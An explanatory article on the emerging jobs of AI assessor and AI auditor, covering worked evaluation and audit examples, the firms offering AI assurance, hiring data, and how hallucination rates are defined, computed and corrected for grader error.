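# AI assessors and AI auditors: measuring hallucination, tracking improvement and documenting what models do

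## What do AI assessors and AI auditors do?

An AI assessor's job is to test and compare models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, to learn what each one is good at, how often it makes things up and whether a new version improves on the last. An AI auditor investigates what a model or its developer did and why, checks the developer's claims against evidence, and documents the result for people who could not do the checking themselves. Both are needed because a model writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, and businesses now let models answer customers, sort job applications and spend money.

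Both titles appear in Robert Capps's *A.I. Might Take Your Job* (2025), a June feature in the New York Times Magazine that lists 22 jobs AI might create. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, told Capps that "A.I. auditors" would dig into a model and document it for technical, explanatory or liability purposes. Their readers would include engineers who need to fix the model, people who want to know why it turned down their application, and those who decide who is liable. The article groups the jobs under trust, integration and taste, with the auditor under trust and the "A.I. assessor" under integration. Capps, a former editorial director of Wired, later discussed these headings with the podcaster Jeff Wilser in *The New Jobs That AI Might Create*. By 2025, academics had been auditing advertising and hiring algorithms for about a decade.

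### Some vocabulary

A model is a very large mathematical function with numerical settings that a developer has tuned on text, images or other data. A language model takes in text, computes which words are likely to come next, and writes them a piece at a time. Developers release models in dated, fixed versions called snapshots, and two snapshots sold under the same name can behave differently.

Customers usually deal with a system rather than a model alone. The system includes the model, the instructions a business has written for it, a search function or database, tools for tasks such as sending email, and filters that block some requests. An error can start in any of these parts. If an insurer's chatbot quotes the wrong price, the model may have invented it or copied it correctly from last year's price list in the database. These errors need different repairs, and different people may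 be to blame.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so it can be used to compare models on the same test. A high score is evidence of skill at those questions, but an assessor has to find out separately how far that skill carries over to a particular company's customers. A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice answers. Free-written answers need a human expert or, more cheaply, a second model as the grader. Either can make mistakes, so a published score reflects the grader's errors as well as the model's.

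A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its source material. For example, a customer asks whether a home insurance policy covers a stolen bicycle, and the policy document never mentions bicycles. If the model replies that the policy covers them up to $500, it is hallucinating. It could instead abstain by saying that it couldn't find an answer, which might annoy the customer but wouldn't mislead them.

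### How the jobs differ

An assessor tries to find out which model does a job best, or whether a new version is better than the old one. The assessor runs tests under controlled conditions, then gives the client a set of scores and a recommendation, which the client does not have to follow.

An auditor starts from a past event or a claim someone has made, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice or a developer announcing that its model was safe to release. Tests help here too, but the auditor also wants logs, version histories, internal messages, minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and interviews with the people who were there. The auditor then reports findings, each tied to its evidence. Regulators, insurers and customers rely on those findings but can't repeat the work, so the auditor has to state what they checked and what they took on trust.

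The two jobs still overlap. An auditor who doubts a published score will rerun the test, and an assessor who checks a vendor's sales claims before recommending a purchase is doing a small audit. People outside the field don't always keep the names separate either. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Global Accounting Bodies Call on Firms to Check AI Systems* (2025), a policy paper from the accounting firm EY and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants advised companies to check their systems' technical performance, internal governance and compliance with regulation. Technical performance is an assessor's subject and the other two are an auditor's, but the paper called all three "AI assessments". When EY (2025) announced the paper, it urged policymakers to define clearly the purpose, components, methodology and criteria of such assessments.

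Accountants do not agree on the word "audit". In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware warned against "AI audit" because it sounds like a financial audit done with the help of AI. She preferred "assurance over AI", but "assurance" is a regulated term in many places, so her company calls its product an evaluation report. Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) expected that auditors would be more likely to test whether the system works when the client is a developer, and would examine governance more closely when the client only uses AI.

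### Two assignments

Suppose a home insurer wants a model to answer customers' questions about their policies, and hires an assessor to pick one.

The assessor first asks the insurer which mistakes would be most serious. Telling a customer that they have cover when they do not, for example, is worse than passing the question to a member of staff. Public benchmarks can help to shortlist candidates, but they contain none of this insurer's policies, so the assessor takes 400 real questions from the call records and removes the names. Claims staff then write the correct answer to each question and cite the clause that supports it. Every candidate gets the same questions, policy documents and instructions, and the assessor records the snapshot and settings so that others can repeat the test. A grader sorts the answers into right, wrong and abstained, and claims staff check a sample of the grading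 by hand.

Suppose that Model A gets 352 questions right and 28 wrong, and abstains on 20. Model B gets 340 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 52. A is more accurate, at 88% to B's 85%, but it gives 20 more wrong answers, while B passes 32 more questions to staff. If a wrong answer costs the insurer *w* and a question passed to staff costs *c*, then A costs 28*w* + 20*c* and B costs 8*w* + 52*c*, so B is cheaper whenever *w* is more than 1.6 times *c*. That is almost certainly the case here, where a wrong answer can be a false promise of cover and a question passed to staff means a phone call. The assessor recommends B, reports how much of the gap could be due to chance, and advises the insurer to rerun the test when the developer changes the snapshot.

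The auditor's job is different. Suppose a developer has published a system card, the report released with a model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards. In it, the developer claims that the model refuses 99% of requests for help with building weapons, and that a safety committee reviewed this result before release. An outside team of auditors then examines both claims.

The team first breaks the claims into statements it can check about a number, the model that number applies to, and the date of a meeting. It then negotiates which records it may read, whether it may run its own tests, and whether the developer can change the report. Suppose the logs confirm the 99% refusal rate, but the test used a snapshot three weeks older than the one on sale and a filter that some business customers do not have. The team reruns the test on what those customers get and finds a refusal rate of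 96%. The minutes show that the committee met two days after the release.

The team finds that the number is accurate for the older snapshot with its filter, but that the evidence does not support it for the product those customers bought. It also finds that the statement about the committee is false. The developer sees a draft and may correct errors of fact. The final report lists the records the team asked for but did not get. A good assessor could have found the 96%, but only someone with a right to see the minutes could have found out about the meeting.

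Real work of this sort can extend beyond one system card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of the most advanced developers, using deep access to non-public information. These would cover a company's products on sale, the models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

### Who does the work now

Evaluation teams inside the companies that build the models do much of the testing, trying out each version before release. A few developers' boards may also come to rely on internal auditors, who check whether the company's risk procedures work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have internal auditors. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible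 for giving the board, or its equivalent, assurance about how the company manages systemic risk.

Assessors outside the AI developers include commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of models; nonprofits such as METR, which studies what AI agents can do by themselves; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models, but they too depend largely on developers' cooperation for access to a model before its public release.

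Some firms that built their business on certifying computer security have moved into AI. One is Schellman, whose chief executive, Avani Desai, wrote *Schellman CEO* (2026) about a loophole in the White House's agreement with AI companies. Another is A-LIGN, the firm behind Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which calls for rules for auditors under the same agreement. Both firms have an obvious interest, since they sell the service they are writing about, and they may soon have more customers. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor, both by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

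Seamans had the accounting firms in mind as employers, and told Capps that he expected all the big ones to offer "A.I. audits" within five years, or by the middle of 2030. The four largest, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, all announced services in a little over fourteen months. PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI on June 3, two weeks before Capps's article came out. Around then, Deloitte and EY confirmed that they were developing services too, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*. KPMG announced its own that September, as Bramwell (2025) reported in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*. EY (2026) followed on April 7, in a press release mostly about using AI in its ordinary financial audits, and Deloitte (2026) announced "expanded" services on August 12.

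It is less clear whether they sell what Seamans described. PwC UK (2025) offers formal independent assurance over "relevant AI controls" and keeps this separate from its advisory work, which includes testing and validating AI tools. A control is a procedure, such as requiring a named manager to approve every change of model. An accountant can confirm that the manager approved every change without learning why the model told a customer that bicycles were covered. EY's range, as CFOtech US described it, covers diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls. KPMG comes closer, with hands-on statistical testing of AI systems and checks on a model's accuracy and assumptions, alongside formal attestation against a standard, but none of its listed services is aimed at reconstructing why a model did what it did on a given day. A press release is also evidence only that a service is for sale,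 not that anyone has bought it. If an AI audit means independent assurance about how a company manages its AI, Seamans was right about the four largest firms, and it happened more than three years early, but if it means the investigative work he described to Capps, these announcements don't show whether he was right.

### Jobs, pay and certificates

Nobody knows how many people do either job. The US government's Standard Occupational Classification, last revised in 2018, has no entry for them. The closest official figure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection that employment of information security analysts, a related occupation, will grow by 21% between 2025 and 2035. The only other data come from companies that run job sites, which have a commercial interest in an active job market.

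The most detailed figures come from Ladders, a site for jobs paying six figures. Royle (2026), in *The hottest new job pays over $200k*, reported that Ladders had searched 72 million listings and found 2,529 from the first eight and a half months of 2026 that paid at least $100,000 and asked for experience in AI ethics. That is 36% more than in the same period of 2025, though still a small number. In finance and insurance, postings for AI ethics rose from 104 to 238. Of the AI governance, risk and ethics jobs, 41% listed a top salary of $200,000 or more, and Walmart advertised a director's post at up to $416,000. Because Ladders caters to high earners, these figures are a poor guide to ordinary pay.

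"AI ethics" is also only a rough match for assessing or auditing. The wording of the advertisements is closer to auditing, with "governance" in 36% of the text around the term and "compliance" in 32%, against 13% for "bias" and 8% for "fairness". Few employers are hiring under a new title, and only two of the 5,613 postings that asked for AI ethics were for an "AI ethicist". Marc Cenedella, the founder of Ladders, told Royle that companies hire compliance directors, risk managers and engineers and then add AI to the job description.

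LinkedIn's numbers show a similar trend but are harder to interpret. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), cited LinkedIn figures showing that AI safety vacancies grew 91% in twelve months, and that vacancies for "AI forensic analysts", probably the closest job to Seamans's auditor, grew 169%. Without the starting numbers, 169% could mean thousands of jobs or a few dozen. The same report said a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team could earn up to $325,000, which is the top of one pay band. LinkedIn put typical pay in US job postings in August 2026 at about $177,000 for AI jobs and $80,000 for jobs outside AI.

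Many of the certificates on the market are for organizations or systems, including the joint offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that Bramwell (2026) described in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. For individuals, ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an auditing qualification, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a broader one in AI governance. Neither is a license to practice in the way a certified public accountant's is. The technical postings on Ladders tend to ask for three years of coding and a degree in computer science, data science or AI, while the less technical ones often accept a degree in law, ethics or public policy. Cenedella advised applicants to bring an example of a problem they had caught early,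 such as an AI agent approving refunds against company policy.

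## What counts as a hallucination, and how is the rate calculated?

The home insurer's assessor compared two models by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most published tests reduce such counts to one figure, the hallucination rate, but testers disagree about which errors to count and what total to divide them by. The same model can therefore have a rate of 10% on one test and 70% on another without either figure being wrong.

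### What the tests count

Some tests count false statements about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Other tests count any statement that the supplied document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of medical summarization, uses the word in this sense and treats omission as a separate fault, so a summary of a patient's record can leave out a dangerous allergy and still have no hallucinations.

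Another group is invented items, such as nonexistent court cases, journal articles and software packages. These are also false statements about the world, but they are easier to check because the tester only has to look for the item.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the insurer raised the deductible on its home policy from $250 to $500 in January but left last year's policy in the chatbot's database. A customer asks what the deductible is. If the model answers "$250", the answer is false, although the document supports it. If it answers "$500", the answer is true, but the document doesn't support it. If it answers "$500, under clause 31" and the policy has only 24 clauses, it has also invented a citation, though a test that checked only the figure would mark the answer right.

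*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used an extreme scoring rule on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The models got no supporting text and were scored as if they should decline every question, so any answer counted as a hallucination, even a correct one from memory. This rule makes sense for a chatbot that may answer only from a policy document, but it doesn't measure what a model knows.

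Researchers also divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but their definitions vary. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, as when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. In work on summaries, "extrinsic" often describes a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and that may well be true.

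### From questions to a rate

A hallucination rate depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. Hard questions produce more hallucinations than easy ones, and small differences in the task also matter. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reported that GPT-5 was slightly better than its predecessors at working out when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. But the investigative group Bellingcat found GPT-5 much worse than an older model at the closely related task of locating photographs.

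The tester then decides the correct answers before running any model, which exposes bad questions. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had too many possible answers, so the test's makers narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They dropped a question about the output of a copper mine because it could not be fixed.

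Before running the test, the tester has to decide whether to let the model search the web, whether to give it a document, and what to tell it about abstaining. Instructions about abstaining can greatly change the error rate. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 questions of a test called SimpleQA. With a plain prompt, the model declined 63.2% of them and got 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, it declined 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong.

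After grading, the tester counts the grades and divides by a total. The tester would still have to choose which total to use, even with perfect grading and an unlimited sample.

### Short factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on exact facts such as dates, names and numbers. A software agent running GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The agent tried the questions on leading models and kept only the questions that were hard enough, so the results show how a model behaves near the limits of its knowledge and will overstate how often it errs on everyday questions. The model under test has no documents or search tool, and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

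A second model gives each answer one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grade is not attempted.

The boundaries between grades are partly conventional. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, though most people would call it incomplete rather than made up. If a model's response to a question about who devised a thought experiment is "I don't know", followed by two suggested philosophers, the grade is "not attempted" even if one of them is right.

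From the four grades come two main figures:

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, so it measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the edition of October 2026, keeps these definitions but drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so scores from the old and new editions aren't comparable.

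SimpleQA Verified also uses short questions without documents. Haas and colleagues at Google (2025) built its set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA by removing duplicates and wrong reference answers and rebalancing the topics. Its headline figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This equals 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions). A model can't get a high F-score by answering a few questions correctly and skipping the rest, or by answering every question but getting many wrong.

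To test whether models make things up, Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining pieces of real names into 62,411 terms and entities that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any answer about the remaining names is a hallucination by definition, so the grader only has to decide whether the model abstained. The hallucination rate is the share of all queries on which the model did not abstain.

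The wording of the query also affects the rate. Across six small open models, the rate was 16.2% when Jung and Gonen asked whether an invented thing existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists. A model could score a perfect 0% by refusing every question, and the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones. An assessor who uses a test like this should therefore include real names too.

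### Documents, long answers and finished work

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from business documents, runs a leaderboard for summaries. Each model gets a passage and an instruction to summarize it using only what the passage contains. A checking model trained by Vectara then scores how consistent the summary is with the passage, and any summary below a cut-off counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that fall below the cut-off, with refusals reported separately. A summary with one false detail can therefore count the same as a summary with ten, and very short, dull summaries are the least likely to be counted as hallucinations.

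Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark is designed to prevent models from scoring well by evading requests. At its launch in December 2024, it had 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to about 20,000 words. Judge models first check whether a response properly addresses the request and disqualify it if it doesn't, even if it is accurate. They then check whether the document supports everything in the response. The score is the share of responses that pass both checks, averaged over the judges.

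A biography can contain forty true statements and two false ones, so the hallucination rate for longer answers depends on whether the unit is the response or the individual claim. Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, but concede that it would be natural to consider degrees of error in open-ended writing. In *FActScore* (2023), Min and colleagues had already split biographies into short claims with one fact each, checked every claim against Wikipedia, and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. This measure is finer, but a model can score better by writing less.

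*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims by web search and scores them on precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that the search supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, the number of supported facts a reader would want, up to a maximum of 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

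For example, if one answer has 18 supported claims out of 20 and another has 51 out of 60, FActScore rates the short answer higher, 90% to 85%. With the target *K* set at 64, the long answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.43. If a single error makes an answer fail, both fail. *VeriScore* (Song and colleagues, 2024) makes a different correction by extracting only verifiable claims, so that opinions and advice no longer count as unsupported facts.

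Finished work, such as a contract or a legal memo, calls for a stricter rule. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each deliverable against a list of criteria and check it against the task's source documents. A deliverable that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This is close to how a client would judge it, since one invented precedent can ruin an otherwise excellent brief. However, the score is not a hallucination rate, because a low score could come from missed criteria, hallucinations or both.

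The totals behind the main figures differ as follows.

| Test | What it counts | Divided by | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience (rate) | Wrong short answers | Questions not answered correctly | Lowers the rate |
| PhantomBench | Any reply that isn't an abstention | All queries | Lowers the rate |
| Vectara | Summaries with unsupported content | Summaries produced | None |
| FACTS Grounding | Adequate, fully supported responses | All requests | Lowers the score |
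| FActScore | Supported claims | Claims made | None |

### Which figure for which decision?

Suppose two models each answer 100 short questions, and the grader gives no partial marks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong | 21 | 8 |
| Declined | 9 | 72 |
| Hallucination rate | 21/30 = 70% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Net score | 49 | 12 |
| Wrong share of answers given | 21/91 = 23% | 8/28 = 29% |
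| Wrong share of all questions | 21% | 8% |
| F-score | 73% | 31% |

A customer who gets an answer from B is more likely to be misled than one who gets an answer from A, even though B's hallucination rate is one-seventh of A's.

Someone deciding whether to check an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. A manager who wants to know how many customers will be misled needs the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions. Out of 1,000 questions, A would give about 210 wrong answers and B about 80. The hallucination rate is most useful to an engineer who plans to add a search tool or a member of staff as a fallback, because the fallback only helps if the model declines to answer when it doesn't have the correct answer. B declines on 72 of the 80 questions it can't answer correctly, and A on 9 of 30. Jackson and colleagues suggest on similar grounds that models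 with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit systems that pass questions to other tools.

To choose between the two, a buyer needs to decide how heavily to weigh errors. The net score gives wrong and right answers equal weight. If a wrong answer instead counts *L* times as much as a right one, A scores 70 − 21*L* and B scores 20 − 8*L*. B overtakes A only when *L* is greater than 50/13, or about 3.8. By then both scores are negative, since B's falls below zero at 2.5 and A's at 3.3, and the buyer would do better to use neither model. So although B has a seventh of A's hallucination rate, it is not the best choice at any value of *L* on this test. Different instructions might make A more cautious.

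A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A penalty also doesn't suit every kind of work. In its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis argued that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work.

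### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2025 paper, think this is a large part of why hallucinations persist. They revised their argument for *Nature* in 2026 and added experiments.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They imagine using the model to classify statements as valid or invalid, on a test set that is half valid and half invalid. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus two corrections that are usually small. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but knowing a million birthdays doesn't help it predict the next one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear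 there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

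When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model has an incentive to guess. If its best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

Now take off *L* points for a wrong answer. Guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*. A tester who wants answers only above some confidence *t* should therefore set

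*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, which is the rule behind the net score. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), and 90% gives 9. A business can also set the threshold from its own costs. If a wrong answer costs the insurer ten times as much as passing a question to staff, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, and the matching penalty is 9.

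The F-score in SimpleQA Verified reduces the incentive to guess but does not remove it. One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. That threshold is about 37% for Model A and 16% for Model B, so the incentive to guess is stronger for Model B, the weaker model.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, in what they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious the tester wants it to be. They also propose that testers add open rubrics to widely reported benchmarks instead of building more hallucination tests.

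They have some evidence that this would change which models look best. On SimpleQA with plain questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by 4.6 points, but it gave 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, getting 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%.

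In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. Under plain accuracy scoring, this check lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. When the scoring rule was stated and wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that reduces hallucinations.

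### Replies to the argument

The most fundamental objection is that better scoring can't help, because a model cannot tell when it should abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model cannot detect that its words lack a basis in fact, so "I don't know" is just another phrase it learns to produce in certain contexts. The experiment with Gemini is evidence against the strong form of this claim. Its scores imply that, per 100 questions asked without a stated rule, the check withheld about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones. Random selection would have withheld about 21 right and 8 wrong. Disagreement between a model's own answers therefore helps identify which ones are wrong, although a model that answers only once may make no use of it.

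Other critics accept that benchmarks create this incentive but think they are only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to the people who rate answers during training, because they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that new scoring rules affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark, and that the remaining improvement must come from training for honesty.

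Two papers suggest that such training works. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward. This score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. Their method improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) rewarded abstention directly and found that a moderate reward cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

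A well-calibrated model can still have a high hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, would be perfectly calibrated.

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, also raised a commercial objection, reported in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. He said the changes could raise costs dramatically and that users might leave a chatbot that kept admitting ignorance. He may be right about consumer products, but an insurer that has to honor or fight over every false promise of cover has different reasons for choosing a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true, but abstaining usually means giving fewer right answers, 10 fewer per 100 questions in the Gemini experiment.

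Kalai and colleagues admit that open rubrics are artificial, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Their results also show that stating the scoring rule is not enough to stop models from guessing too much. When they announced penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models abstained more often, but without the agreement check each still guessed so often that it would have scored higher by declining every question.

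## How accurate is a published hallucination rate?

A published hallucination rate can be wrong even when the tester has settled what to count and what to divide by. The grader may misjudge answers, the sample may be too small, the answer key may contain mistakes, and the test may differ from the work that customers give the model. For a model that rarely hallucinates, the grader's mistakes are often the largest source of error.

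### Grader error

A grader can pass a hallucination, or it can flag a sound answer as one. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The test then gives

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model hallucinates in 4% of its answers, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 answers, 40 are hallucinations, and the grader flags 36 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 other answers. The measured hallucination rate is therefore 84 in 1,000, or 8.4%, more than twice the true rate, and 57% of the flagged answers are false alarms.

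This happens because sound answers outnumber hallucinations by 24 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. The grader's errors also make improvement look smaller than it is. If the developer halves the true rate from 4% to 2%, the observed rate only falls from 8.4% to 6.7%. When the true rate is above one-third, the observed rate is too low instead of too high.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

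true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.034/0.85, or 4%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for tests that use a model as the grader.

### How well do models grade?

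Models are very good at comparing a short answer with a key. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same 400 short answers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.97 between the model and one person, 0.93 between the model and the other, and 0.95 between the two people.

The results are worse when people look up the facts instead of relying on the answer key. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators do this for 400 answers to general-knowledge questions. A model that graded from the key accepted about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected about 20% of the right ones. With those error rates, a model that is wrong 10% of the time would appear to be wrong about 28% of the time. Feng and colleagues then gave a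 grader facts retrieved using only the question, so that the answer couldn't influence the search. It rejected only about 8% of the right answers but accepted about 7% of the wrong ones.

High agreement can also hide a large bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI assessor and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. But the assessor marked 37.9% of the answers wrong and the raters only 28.0%, because in nearly all the disagreements only the assessor marked the answer wrong. It tended to reject answers that were true but not specific enough.

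Checking claims against documents is harder. A leading commercial model got 74.9% of the labels right in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). The graders in *DocScope* (2026), which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did better, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 against human labels. The human annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.61 on a similar scale.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grade claims taken from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The graders labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, which is harder than a yes-or-no judgment. Given the relevant web page, GPT-5.1 agreed with professional annotators on 74% of claims and Claude Sonnet 5 on 75%. On claims that directly answered the question, where an error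 matters most, agreement fell to 71% and 67%. Some smaller graders marked far too many claims as supported when they saw the whole answer around a claim. One marked 54% of claims as supported without the whole answer and 93% with it, although it was instructed to judge only the claim.

Human checkers make mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right at first, and 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from models whose verdicts differed from the existing labels. Assessors who want reliable human labels should therefore show checkers the evidence for both verdicts.

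Sometimes a published rate is wrong because of a few lines of scoring code. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a script that could parse only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA and scored the rest as wrong. Reading a few dozen raw answers would have exposed the problem.

### What correction can and cannot do

To use the correction, an assessor has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have checked by hand. This adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

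variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate, *r* the corrected rate, *n* the number of answers tested, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. People have checked *m*₀ sound answers and *m*₁ hallucinations. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 hand-checked answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide, even with an unlimited number of test answers.

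That is too wide for a low rate. In the 4% example, suppose there are 500 test answers and people have checked 100 hallucinations and 100 sound answers. The formula gives roughly 4% ± 5.6 points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so checking more sound answers helps. With 400 sound answers and 50 hallucinations, the margin falls to 3.8 points. But if people graded 450 randomly chosen answers and ignored the model's grades, the margin would be only 1.8 points.

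When hallucinations are rare, it can be better to use the grader as a filter and have a person recheck the answers it flags. The grader would flag about 42 of the 500 answers, and the recheck would find about 24 false alarms. The remaining error would be the about two hallucinations that the grader missed, which the assessor can look for by checking a sample of the unflagged answers.

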